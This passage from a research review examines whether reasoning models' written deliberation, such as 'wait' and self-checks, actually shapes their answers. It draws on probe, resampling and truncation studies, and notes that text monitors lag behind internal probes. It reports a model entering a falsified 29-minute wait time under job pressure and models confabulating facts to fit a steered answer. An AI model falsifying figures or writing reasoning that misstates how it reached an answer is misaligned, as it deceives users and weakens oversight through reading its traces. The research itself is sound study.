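Consequential steps were also more common where reasoning should matter more. Almost every response to an AIME problem had at least one, while a smaller share of responses did on GSM8K and MATH-500. A hint made such steps less common. Du and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model 100 stories about everyday conflicts and asked whether the author was in the wrong. Without a hint, 58 per cent of its responses had a consequential step. When the prompt included a supposed expert's opinion, the model still wrote out its deliberation, but it agreed with the expert 95 per cent of the time. Only 15 per cent of these responses had a consequential step, so the outcome was usually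 predictable from the start.

### Why a predictable answer may still need reasoning

Du and colleagues found that better performance came mainly from responses whose chance of success was high from the first step. The share of such responses rose from 24 to 61 per cent when the smallest model wrote long traces. They describe these problems as effectively solved before the response begins, but that doesn't mean the model could solve them without reasoning.

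The 50 continuations behind each estimate include all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a high value at the first step means that the model will probably succeed by reasoning, not that it could skip the reasoning. Suppose a model multiplies two four-digit numbers correctly 98 per cent of the time when it writes out its working, but only 5 per cent of the time when it must answer at once. Its value is 0.98 from the first step, so no line of the working has much advantage, even though the model needs the working. Forced answering would reveal this dependence, which resampling misses.

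Du and colleagues acknowledge that a logically necessary step can have zero advantage, and the same applies to "wait". In the earlier notation for outcome reward, where the model writes the word with probability p and succeeds with probability Q₁ if it does and Q₀ if it doesn't, the advantage of writing "wait" is:

Q₁ − V = (1 − p)(Q₁ − Q₀)

Suppose a model writes the word that introduces a check with probability p = 0.95, and its chance of success is Q₁ = 0.9 with the word and Q₀ = 0.5 without it. The word's advantage is then only 0.02, far too small for the step to count as consequential, yet blocking the word and the check would lower the chance of success from 88 to 50 per cent. Because this measure gives a low score to a useful check that the model almost always makes, the rarity of consequential steps can't show that the other steps are decorative.

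### Whether the text reveals which steps matter

Du and colleagues also tested whether language models could identify the important steps from the text alone. They fine-tuned some of the models on steps whose importance they had already measured. The models without this training did better than chance but scored far below the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed.

The fine-tuned models did well only on responses that ended in a wrong answer. In those responses, 55 to 60 per cent of the steps that the stronger models ranked in the top 0.5 per cent for importance were consequential, compared with 8 to 16 per cent in responses that ended correctly. These results come from the same sets of problems used in training, where random guessing would be right about 2 per cent of the time. Wrong answers may be easier to judge because the consequential step is often the one that states the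 answer.

A reader can therefore recognise a sentence as a self-check without knowing whether it made any difference. This applies to researchers who use language models to label behaviour in traces. It probably also applies to people who read a trace to see how a model reached its answer, although the study tested no human readers.

### Limits of editing a trace

Changing numbers tests only numerical content. If an experimenter changes "Wait, 7 × 13 = 91" to "Wait, 7 × 13 = 93", the model may answer differently, but both versions express the same doubt and the same plan to check. Deleting a sentence with no numbers is a different test, because it removes any doubt or plan the sentence expresses. For everyday questions without numbers, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the steps to be subtly wrong. Most steps again had low scores, so the pattern is not confined to arithmetic.

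Testing one step at a time can also miss steps that do the same job, like the duplicated multiplication described earlier. If either of two checks is enough to correct a mistake, each looks unnecessary when tested alone, even though deleting both would leave the answer wrong. The sufficiency half of the True-Thinking Score catches some of these cases because it also alters the numbers in any earlier check. Pruning many steps at once can also find them.

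Edited text is also unlike anything the model would have written. An altered step such as "7 × 13 = 93" may stand out as an error, and the planted-error test described earlier shows that models can react to such mistakes. If the model notices the wrong number and rejects it, the answer stays the same and the step scores as decorative, even though the model read it closely. A step written after the answer was settled, which the model had no reason to use, would get the same low score. Resampling avoids this ambiguity because the model writes every continuation itself, but it can't remove the word "wait" while keeping the check that follows.

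## Evidence from models' internal states

Editing a reasoning trace can disturb more than the step under study, so some researchers leave the trace unchanged and look for the upcoming answer in the model's internal states. If the careful style has no function, the answer should usually be fixed before the model writes that it is reconsidering. The clearest evidence against this would be an answer that is not yet fixed when the model writes "wait" and that changes soon after.

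### Reading an answer before the model writes it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished trace. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on four-option multiple-choice questions.

- An attention probe reads the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes for every token. It learns which tokens in the trace so far to weight most, and turns their combined activations into a probability for each option.
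- Forced answering, as in the earlier truncation tests, makes the model pick an option partway through the trace.
- A monitor, here Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads only the text so far and names the option the model is heading for, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't show one.

The best probe for DeepSeek-R1 predicted the final answer 88.0 per cent of the time on MMLU-Redux, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. This figure is an average over all points in a trace, including the beginning. A simpler probe that used only one token at a time reached 31.9 per cent, not much better than guessing.

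A probe could in principle work out part of the answer itself instead of reading it from the model's activations. As a control, the team trained a probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2 per cent. But that probe would have failed on new questions whatever the activations contained, so its score does not rule out this possibility. Forced answering provides better evidence because the model itself supplies the answer.

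The monitor is also instructed to prefer "N/A" to an early guess, whereas the probe always names an option and is sometimes right by luck. This difference in method accounts for some of the early gap between the two.

### Recall questions and hard science questions

Many MMLU questions require only recall. On these, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On the difficult science questions of GPQA Diamond, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

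Boppana and colleagues summarise this with a performativity rate. They divide the traces into twentieths, fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and average the difference between the slopes:

rate = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80 to 95 per cent over a trace and the monitor's rises from 20 to 95 per cent, the slopes over the whole trace are 0.15 and 0.75, and the rate is the difference, 0.60. A rate near 0 means that extra text raises both accuracies about equally.

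| Model and questions | Rate using the probe | Rate using forced answering |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The rate measures how the gap between the probe and the monitor changes over a trace, not the share of the trace that is performative. If the probe stayed 30 points ahead throughout, the rate would be 0 even though the text left out much of what the probe detected. DeepSeek-R1's low rate on GPQA therefore shows that its text and internal state developed together, but the text may still have left out information. For GPT-OSS, harder questions only halved the rate.

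One MMLU question asked DeepSeek-R1 what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave option B a probability of more than 90 per cent from the end of the prompt onward. The model still wrote that it needed to "recall the term" and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

The other question asked what `print tuple[0]` outputs in Python 3. The probe's prediction was at first option B, which fits Python 2, and its confidence reached 90 per cent after the model had considered each option. At step 38, the model began to consider how Python 3 differs. It corrected itself in the text, and the probe's prediction changed to option C at about the same time. This is close to the result that would count against the hypothesis, except that the answer had looked nearly settled before the correction.

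The team also tested models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters that were distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probe for the smallest model started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. This model had learned its reasoning style by imitating DeepSeek-R1, yet it seemed to depend on its trace more than DeepSeek-R1 did on the same questions. However, the probes for the distilled models were less accurate overall, which could explain some of the difference.

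### Second thoughts in confident and less confident traces

Boppana and colleagues also used Gemini to identify steps where the model backtracked, had a realisation or reconsidered. They separated out the traces in which the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90 per cent throughout. These made up 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

| Changes of course per step | Confident throughout | All other traces |
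|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, reconsiderations | 0.015 | 0.033 |
| DeepSeek-R1, realisations | 0.004 | 0.009 |
| DeepSeek-R1, backtracks | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all three | 0.020 | 0.045 |
| GPT-OSS, all three | 0.053 | 0.096 |

The paper's abstract says that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The table supports a weaker claim, that they are about twice as common when the model is less sure. DeepSeek-R1 changed course about twice per 100 steps in the confident traces and four or five times per 100 in the others. Its overall rate was 3.8 per 100, which implies that roughly 15 per cent of these steps came from traces where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. The other 85 per cent did not all come from traces with large shifts either, because the less confident group also includes any trace in which the probe stayed at 60 per cent.

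Even the weaker claim counts against the idea that models express second thoughts regardless of how uncertain they are. But it doesn't show that the second thoughts have any effect. Hard questions could cause both lower confidence and more reconsideration, as in the studies of observed traces. Gemini was also instructed to flag only "genuine course changes", so it may have skipped many uses of "wait" that changed nothing, and the hypothesis is mainly about markers of that kind.

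The order of events should be more informative. A marker that comes before a shift may have helped to cause it, while one that comes after may only reflect it. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and looked ten steps ahead.

On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 was about twice as likely to reconsider after a shift as in stretches without one, but on GPQA it was not. For GPT-OSS, the marker of reconsideration came before the shift in some comparisons and after it in others, and the results changed with the window and the threshold. Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple local relationship between shifts and these markers. Their evidence therefore links reconsideration to uncertain traces but does not show what any particular "wait" does.

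### The state just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied the activations of an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 just before it wrote "wait". They broke these activations into 32,768 components, called features, and estimated how much each one raised or lowered the probability of "wait". They then strengthened or weakened the 50 features that promoted the word most and the 50 that suppressed it most.

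Some features seemed to control only the word "wait". Strengthening them produced strings like "WaitWait", and weakening them made the word disappear. Other features changed the reasoning that followed, so that the model returned to its first approach, expressed uncertainty or concluded. The model's state before "wait" is therefore connected to the reasoning that follows as well as to the word, although the team demonstrated these effects on only one problem, about prime numbers.

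They also measured accuracy on 100 mathematics problems while strengthening four features one at a time. Three made the responses 21 to 39 per cent longer and left accuracy between 79 and 84 per cent, compared with 81 per cent before. The fourth, which promotes "wait", made them 45 per cent longer and cut accuracy to 61 per cent. Pushing a model to deliberate more can therefore lengthen its responses without making more of them correct, but strengthening a feature artificially may affect the model differently from a "wait" it writes unprompted.

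A model can also revise an answer without words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies models that reason in internal steps instead of text. It counts a reversal when one answer leads for at least three steps, then another leads for at least three and becomes final. Reversals happened in 32 per cent of cases, and accuracy was 34 per cent higher in those cases than in the rest. In 72 per cent of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. The process of revision is evidently separable from the language of revision, as it must be for the hypothesis to be possible.

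### Answers that are readable before the trace begins

Ordinary instruction-tuned models are a simpler case because their traces are short and their answers are often predictable in advance. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes on the last token before the trace in small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B on four sets of yes-or-no questions. The last column gives the chance that the probe ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing would score 0.5.

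| Questions | Accuracy without a trace | Accuracy with a trace | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Plausibility of sports statements | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The more the reasoning trace added, the harder it was to decode the answer from the model's internal states in advance. This matches the difference between MMLU and GPQA.

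Cox and colleagues tested whether the early answer influenced the final one by pushing the model's activations towards the opposite answer while it wrote. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in random directions, most clearly in the larger models. In some of the resulting traces, the model invented facts to fit the new answer. After a push towards "yes" on one sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. A trace can therefore look like the source of an answer that the experimenters imposed. But the same pushes rarely changed a reasoning model's answer, so the result may not extend to long traces.

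### Step-by-step timing

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured when the answer appears inside the model and when it appears in the text. They tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step, they converted the model's activations directly into probabilities for the next token, and counted the model as committed to the answer if the correct answer's token had a probability above 0.3. They counted the text as having reached the answer once the correct answer appeared anywhere in it. The two measures agreed on 61.9 per cent of steps.

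This method tracks only the correct answer's token, so it does not detect when a model has settled on a wrong answer. The check on the text is also crude, because a trace with only the question of whether 91 is "prime or not prime" already contains the correct answer.

In one case, Qwen2.5-14B derived a lower bound of 16 for an expression while the measure was still 0.00. The measure rose to 1.00 only at the next step, when the model wrote that the minimum was therefore 16. The measure may sometimes detect that a model is about to write a token rather than that it knows the answer.

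The researchers sorted about 168,000 mismatches into overlapping categories. The largest, "confabulated steps", contained 58.0 per cent of them. They describe these steps as text that continues after the answer has stabilised, but their stated criterion requires only a mismatch in which the probability changes by less than 0.02, even if the probability is low.

All 5,880 of Gemma 3 27B's mismatches fell into this category, although none of its traces showed the answer internally two or more steps before stating it. Li and colleagues attribute this to an unusual feature of the model that compresses its output probabilities, and the share is still 56.5 per cent without Gemma. But across all models, about 85 per cent of the steps in this category came from traces without this early commitment. In some of these steps, the measure may have missed an answer that was already in the text. The 58.0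 per cent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much text follows commitment.

In a sample of 314 traces, the committed answer never changed during these steps. Li and colleagues argue that real checking would sometimes have changed it. However, they selected the steps because the probability hardly moved, so a check that changed the answer would have fallen into another category.

Replacing the text is a better test. In 1,733 traces, researchers swapped one of these steps for text of the same length from another trace and made the model answer. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, while replacing a nearby or random step lowered it by about 2 points. The text of these steps mattered less than other text, but no single step mattered much. The 0.2-point change is an average that includes a fall of 8.8 points on one set of logic problems and a rise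 of 9.7 points on a set about tracking objects.

A model can also depend on its trace when agreement between text and commitment is low. On ProsQA, a planning task, agreement was below 37 per cent for every model, but models scored above 94 per cent with a trace and almost always failed when they had to answer directly.

Three pairs of models in the study differed mainly in whether they had learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. In the 32-billion-parameter pair, "confabulated steps" made up 37.4 per cent of mismatches in the model that had learned from the traces and 57.6 per cent in its counterpart. The two models had nearly the same number of confabulated steps, but the first had more mismatches of other kinds, which lowered the share. By this measure, imitating a reasoning model did not add many more empty steps.

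### The commitment boundary

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, made models answer after every sentence of a reasoning trace to find where the answer settles. They studied gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters on mathematics, logic and science problems. They included only traces that helped, where the model failed without the trace and became much more confident in its answer with it.

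Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in its current answer after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence, pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁. The model counted as committed only if its confidence exceeded the midpoint between its confidence with no trace and its confidence with the full trace. In gpt-oss-20b's MATH-500 traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence often settled the answer.

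The boundary came after 13 to 23 per cent of the trace's tokens for Gemma 4 and 43 to 68 per cent for gpt-oss-20b. Its position depended more on the model than on the problems. Sentences after the boundary often opened with hedging language, but confidence in the answer stayed high. Scalena and colleagues call this later text "epiphenomenal", meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it.

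Before the boundary, however, many traces showed the model becoming confident in one answer and later replacing it with another. Separate attempts at the same problem tended to pass through the same provisional answers, and traces with such answers were more than twice as long as those without. This is good evidence of real revision, although the study doesn't show whether markers like "wait" caused it.

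The team also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its answer in 61 per cent of runs. When they changed the same share after the boundary, it kept its answer in 95 per cent. This comparison may make the later text look less important than it is, because the model could still use the unaltered working before the boundary. Changing half of the later numbers did alter 28 per cent of the answers, so the later text could still affect the result.

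### Stopping once the answer is settled

If text after commitment is useless, stopping there should not reduce a model's accuracy. Both teams tested this. Boppana and colleagues stopped the model once the probe's confidence passed a threshold and took the probe's prediction as the answer. Goodfire's company summary, *Reasoning Theater*, gives their results for a 95 per cent threshold. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise a final answer and stopped the model after the probe had done so once, or several times in a row. The accuracy column shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

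| Model and questions | When the trace stops | Tokens saved | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | Probe at 95% | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | Probe at 95% | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | Probe at 80% | 50% | 97% |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | Probe at 95% | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | Probe at 95% | 26.1% | 98.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | One "final" reading | 39% | 89% |
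| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | Five in a row | 26% | 98% |

These savings are strong evidence that models write more reasoning than they need. DeepSeek-R1 lost no accuracy on GPQA when it stopped with a third of its reasoning left, even though its performativity rate on that benchmark was almost zero.

The losses elsewhere are larger than they look. If a model normally gets 90 of 100 questions right, keeping 96.7 per cent of its accuracy means getting 87 right, so its errors rise from 10 to 13. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, gpt-oss-20b's accuracy fell from 97 to 86 per cent while it saved only 6 per cent of its tokens. Some of these errors come from the probes rather than from the missing text, but the results don't show that all of the later text was useless.

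### Text after commitment as a check

Researchers can locate a commitment boundary only by looking back from the final answer, so by definition the text after it ends with the same answer. While the model was writing, the answer could still have changed. In the Python example, a rule that stopped at 90 per cent confidence would have returned the wrong option. If checks that overturn an answer always count as reasoning before the boundary, the checks after it will look useless, even though checking regularly can be useful when most checks change nothing.

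Goodfire accepts that it can be rational for a model to keep reasoning when it is already confident, if accuracy is all that matters, and adds that calling reasoning "performative" doesn't imply deception. Scalena and colleagues likewise caution that later text might calibrate the model's confidence or help with a follow-up question. Their test measures only how that text affects the answer the model gives when the experimenter forces it to answer.

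Li and colleagues' results suggest that checking helps most when the model hasn't settled on an answer. They added "Wait, let me verify each step" after a reasoning trace and had the model produce a correction. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on logical deduction rose from 27.5 to 77.5 per cent. On another logic set, where Llama 3.1 8B had committed strongly to its answers, accuracy fell from 87.5 to 65.0 per cent. Each test used only 40 questions, and the researchers didn't compare these results with a second attempt that lacked the cue.

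### Why a model might keep writing

Boppana and colleagues explain the extra text with the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which cooperative speakers follow four maxims. These speakers say what they have reason to believe (quality), keep to the point (relation), give as much information as needed and no more (quantity), and speak clearly (manner).

Outcome-based reinforcement learning doesn't reward a model for informing a reader. But false or irrelevant reasoning tends to produce wrong answers, so this training indirectly favours reasoning traces that are relevant and mostly true. It gives the model no comparable reason to be brief or to state its answer early, so the traces should also be too long and should reveal the answer well after the model has settled on it.

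This account is compatible with the claim that the style comes from human text, because imitation can explain where the second thoughts came from and the lack of any reward for brevity can explain why they persist. The account also fits the earlier result that outcome reward has no consistent effect on idle text. But it may overstate how much the reward encourages truthfulness. A mistake in a calculation can make the answer wrong, whereas "I need to recall the term" brings no penalty if it misdescribes the model's state.

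Boppana and colleagues acknowledge that the account explains less about traces in which the model rationalises an answer after the fact. They also note that DeepSeek-R1's reward depended on more than correctness. One could test the account directly by adding a small penalty per token during training and checking whether the text after the model commits to an answer shrinks first.

### Readable answers and settled answers

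A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use, or an early answer that later text can still change. Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions show the second case. The probes predicted the final answer almost perfectly before the trace began, yet when the researchers substituted a misleading trace, every model changed its answer more than half the time.

*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports a similar case on a very small scale. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash a car. The model recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of sampled runs, even when it could reason at length, so its reasoning trace seldom corrected a wrong initial lean towards walking. Six runs did end with "drive", but in five of them the early internal reading had leaned towards walking, so an early reading of "walk" didn't guarantee that answer.

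The other possibility, that the information is readable but unused, is harder to rule out. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) studied how versions of Olmo 3 7B Instruct add long numbers. Probes could read the carries from one column to the next about equally well before and after reinforcement learning. But when Dalton swapped the relevant activations between problems with different carries, the answers rarely changed as arithmetic requires. One method succeeded in 1.6 per cent of cases before this training and 12.5 per cent after the full training, and another never succeeded. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, so the failure doesn't prove that the model ignores this information.

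The written reasoning had a clearer effect on accuracy. Dalton gave each version of the model traces written by the others and asked for the answer. Every version was more accurate with traces from the one trained by reinforcement learning. That training had made the traces more useful but had barely changed what the probes could decode.

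## Deliberation in advice, moral judgement and other open-ended tasks

People also ask language models whether to accept a job, how to word an apology or who was at fault in an argument. These questions rarely have an agreed answer, so researchers can't count how often reconsidering an answer corrects a mistake. They can test whether deliberation changes the advice, but they need another way to tell whether the change improved it.

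Training also differs, because outcome-based reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer. For advice, developers depend more on ratings of how an answer reads, and raters tend to prefer longer answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers are also poor at checking moral reasoning. Participants missed omissions more often than contradictions, and their trust depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they had spotted an error. Training may therefore reward the appearance of careful reasoning more in these tasks than in mathematics.

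Grading by written criteria doesn't remove the problem. *MoReBench* (2025) consists of 1,000 moral dilemmas, each with at least 20 criteria that experts in moral philosophy wrote for judging the reasoning. A language model checks which criteria a trace meets, so a longer trace has more chances to score. Qwen3-30B's traces scored 70.3 and averaged 3,691 characters, while gpt-oss-120b's scored 50.8 and averaged 1,272. When the score is calculated per 1,000 characters, gpt-oss-120b leads by 39.9 to 19.0, so the ranking depends on how heavily the scoring penalises length. A trace can also earn points for naming a consideration that has no effect on its verdict.

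### Where written reasoning helps most

A 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues found that asking models to reason in writing helped mainly with mathematics and symbolic problems, which suggested that it might do little for advice. But measuring the benefit requires a baseline without written reasoning, and many models write out their reasoning even when asked for only the answer.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, measured how much this matters. They tested 29 open models with up to 35 billion parameters, six larger ones, and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off. They compared each model's accuracy when asked to think step by step with its accuracy in two baselines. In the first, they asked for only the final answer. In the second, they forced the final answer by writing its opening themselves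 and usually stopping the model after 16 tokens.

When asked for the answer alone, the 29 models still wrote more than 16 tokens on 43 per cent of questions in GSM8K and MATH-500, and on 32 per cent in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. Qwen4-Max answered 79 per cent of MATH-500 questions at length, so the first baseline hid most of what it gained from reasoning. The table shows its gains in percentage points.

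| Questions | Gain over requested answers | Gain over forced answers |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH-500 | 2.7 | 16.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 8.0 | 16.2 |

Qwen4-Max seems to gain more from reasoning about logic and language than about mathematics when compared with requested answers, which reverses the older pattern. It gained equally on MATH-500 and BIG-Bench Hard when compared with forced answers, but this comparison may overstate the benefit because forcing an answer can disrupt a model in ways besides cutting off its reasoning. Some tasks benefit very little, such as HotpotQA, where models combine facts from several Wikipedia passages and the median gain across 29 models was 0.7 points.

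The study also bears on overproduction, because it found only a weak tendency for models to answer harder questions at greater length. It measured a question's difficulty by the share of the other models' forced answers that were wrong. In mathematics, each 10-point rise in difficulty multiplied the odds of a long answer by 1.11, so the odds would not quite double as the share of wrong answers rose from 20 to 80 per cent.

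Many long answers contained no reasoning step. The share was 32 per cent on MATH-500 and 37 per cent on GSM8K, which both test mathematics, and 56 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, which mostly tests other kinds of reasoning. Most of the answers without a step only added text such as a restatement of the question.

All of these questions have correct answers. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, came a little closer to practical judgement. In their game, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show it half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the unusual one. In eight models, extended reasoning reduced losses from weighing evidence badly by 10.9 percentage points, but losses from choosing the wrong evidence by only 3.0. Every model still chose evidence less well than people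 did, so there was room for a larger reduction.

One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, used about 8,000 to 12,000 tokens on gathering evidence, the stage where reasoning helped least, and 2,000 to 5,000 on the final decision. If advice works the same way, deliberation will help a model weigh the facts a person provides more than it will help the model identify missing ones.

### Reflection on an open-ended task

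Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models a task with many acceptable answers but clear rules. The models had to produce items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions in which the obvious answer is wrong. In half the sessions they invented new questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions that weren't on the test. Three language models judged the results. When a question failed, the model that produced it explained the failure, wrote advice for itself and tried again.

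The pass rate rose from 23.0 to 44.1 per cent. It could not have fallen, because the models retried only the questions they had failed. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of the pass rate after a second attempt without reflection, assuming that the second attempt succeeds as often as the first.

| Task | First attempt | After reflection | Expected from a second attempt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
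| Inventing questions | 17.2% | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| Finding questions | 28.9% | 60.2% | 49.4% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% | 40.7% |

By this estimate, reflection added nothing when models had to invent questions and may have helped when they had to find them. The estimate is probably a little high, because the retried questions came mostly from sessions that had gone badly. The study's control also suggests that the advice added little, since retrying without it worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. The third kind, which explained the failure, did somewhat better.

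When a second attempt failed, it failed for the same kind of reason as the first 85.4 per cent of the time. A few kinds of failure were so common that chance alone would give 74.7 per cent, so the high figure does not by itself show a complete failure to learn. In one case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and wrongly wrote that it was not on the test. After reflecting, it defended the riddle and submitted it again.

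Reasoning models did no better than the others. The paper's figures for each model imply that the five reasoning models gained about 22 points on average, as did the three others. Weatherhead and colleagues also report that reasoning models gained less, 3.6 points against 11.1, but those figures are hard to reconcile with an overall gain of 21.1.

Rebus puzzles, in which pictures and the arrangement of characters stand for a phrase, also require a solver to abandon one interpretation for another. In *AhaPro*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 400 of these puzzles. Every model's final answers were 0.6 to 11.4 points more accurate than its first ones, so reconsidering changed some solutions. But the models did not keep between 7.7 and 60.2 per cent of the better interpretations they found.

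The researchers then examined cases where two Qwen models had reached a wrong answer and identified a conflict between it and the evidence. With their earlier reasoning left in place, the models kept the wrong answer in 57 and 48 per cent of cases. Removing that reasoning reduced the rates to 25 and 9 per cent, but correct answers became only slightly more common. A reasoning trace can therefore affect an answer by making a model more likely to keep a mistake it has already identified.

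### Whether moral reasons affect the verdict

Models can use much the same moral language whatever the problem. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), Kasat, Singh and colleagues gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. They sorted more than 600 responses by Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. About 86 per cent fell into the two highest stages, compared with roughly 20 per cent of human responses. The researchers call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning models have learned how mature moral reasoning sounds without developing it.

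This is good evidence that the style is fixed, but weak evidence that the reasons don't affect the models' choices. Philosophers and psychologists presumably wrote much of the text about these dilemmas, so a model that learned from it would sound more principled than most adults. The models' choices mostly matched the kind of reasons they gave, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, although some models gave high-minded reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. That association can't show whether the reasons led to the choices or the other way round.

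Replacing the reasons is a more direct test. For 30 dilemmas, *MoReBench* collected expert arguments of about 500 words for each of the two possible actions and inserted them in place of three models' own traces. An argument for the action the model had rejected changed its choice 81 to 92 per cent of the time, while an argument for the action it had chosen did so 1 to 10 per cent of the time. The verdict clearly depended on the trace. But an expert's argument presumably makes its conclusion obvious, so the models may simply have followed that conclusion. A stricter test would remove or reverse one consideration and leave the recommendation unstated.

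In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested how deliberation affects choices made under pressure. In one scenario, a hospital administrator named Dana has to report the average waiting time, which is 38 minutes, but three jobs, including Dana's, depend on a bonus for times below 30. When asked what Dana should do, Olmo 3 7B Instruct chose the honest figure. But it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when it was put in Dana's role with room only for an answer.

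Reblitz-Richardson then asked the models to think about what was at stake before choosing. As a control, he asked them to restate the situation without evaluating it, with the same 512-token limit. Thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the rule-breaking choice by 0.077 in Olmo 3 and by 0.350 in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with the restatement. The control makes this the best evidence here that the content of moral deliberation matters, not only its length. In Olmo 3, a single sentence naming the relevant norm produced about a third of the effect.

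However, deliberating did not always mean weighing the considerations. In other scenarios, where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, deliberation still moved Olmo 3 towards the rule, with no detectable weakening of the effect. In Llama 3.1, the effect shrank to about a seventh of its earlier size. A model may therefore use deliberation to find the rule that applies without checking whether following it would do harm. The experiment tested only deliberation that the researcher requested, not reconsideration that a model produces unprompted.

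Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one comparison, four models judged 100 of these dilemmas twice, once giving the verdict before the explanation and once after it. Changing the order altered 22.8 per cent of verdicts. Moving the same instructions to a different part of the prompt altered 22.5 per cent, and about 8 per cent changed even when the prompt stayed the same. Explaining first therefore affected verdicts about as much as moving the instructions did.

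The researchers also examined 9,831 traces from three reasoning models. The models rechecked their judgement in 45.8 per cent of the traces, and tended to recheck on the same dilemmas. A model's verdicts on a dilemma agreed across the three prompt formats 37.9 per cent of the time when it rechecked under all three, compared with 76.2 per cent when it rechecked under none.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the frequent "but wait" of one model, QwQ-32B, as performative. Their figures fit a simpler explanation, which they give for the overall pattern, that ambiguous dilemmas both lead models to recheck and make their verdicts unstable. If so, models recheck more when dilemmas are harder, which counts against the claim that they recheck too much everywhere. The comparison can't show whether rechecking improved any verdict.

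### What developers ask for

Developers also influence deliberation through written specifications. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, discourages excessive hedging and needless disclaimers. It also says models should adjust their hedging when a wrong answer could cause serious harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats unnecessary warnings and caveats as unhelpful.

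These documents counteract any preference among raters for visible caution. A model trained to follow them might hedge less than its raters would like, or hedge more on serious subjects because its developer wants it to. The amount of hedging in a finished answer is therefore weak evidence of imitation. It is also a poor guide to the trace, which may contain many second thoughts that the answer leaves out.

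When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models only a dilemma, without asking for a verdict, 21.0 per cent of responses assigned no blame, compared with 2.0 per cent or less under two formats that asked for a judgement. Verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent. The form of a question can therefore strongly affect how far a model commits itself. These results don't measure compliance with any specification, though, and practical advice without a verdict may be what the person needed.

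### A proposed test of stakes against difficulty

A test of overproduction doesn't need an answer key if it varies the stakes and the difficulty of a request separately. The following design is a proposal, not a completed study. It uses pairs of requests like these invented ones:

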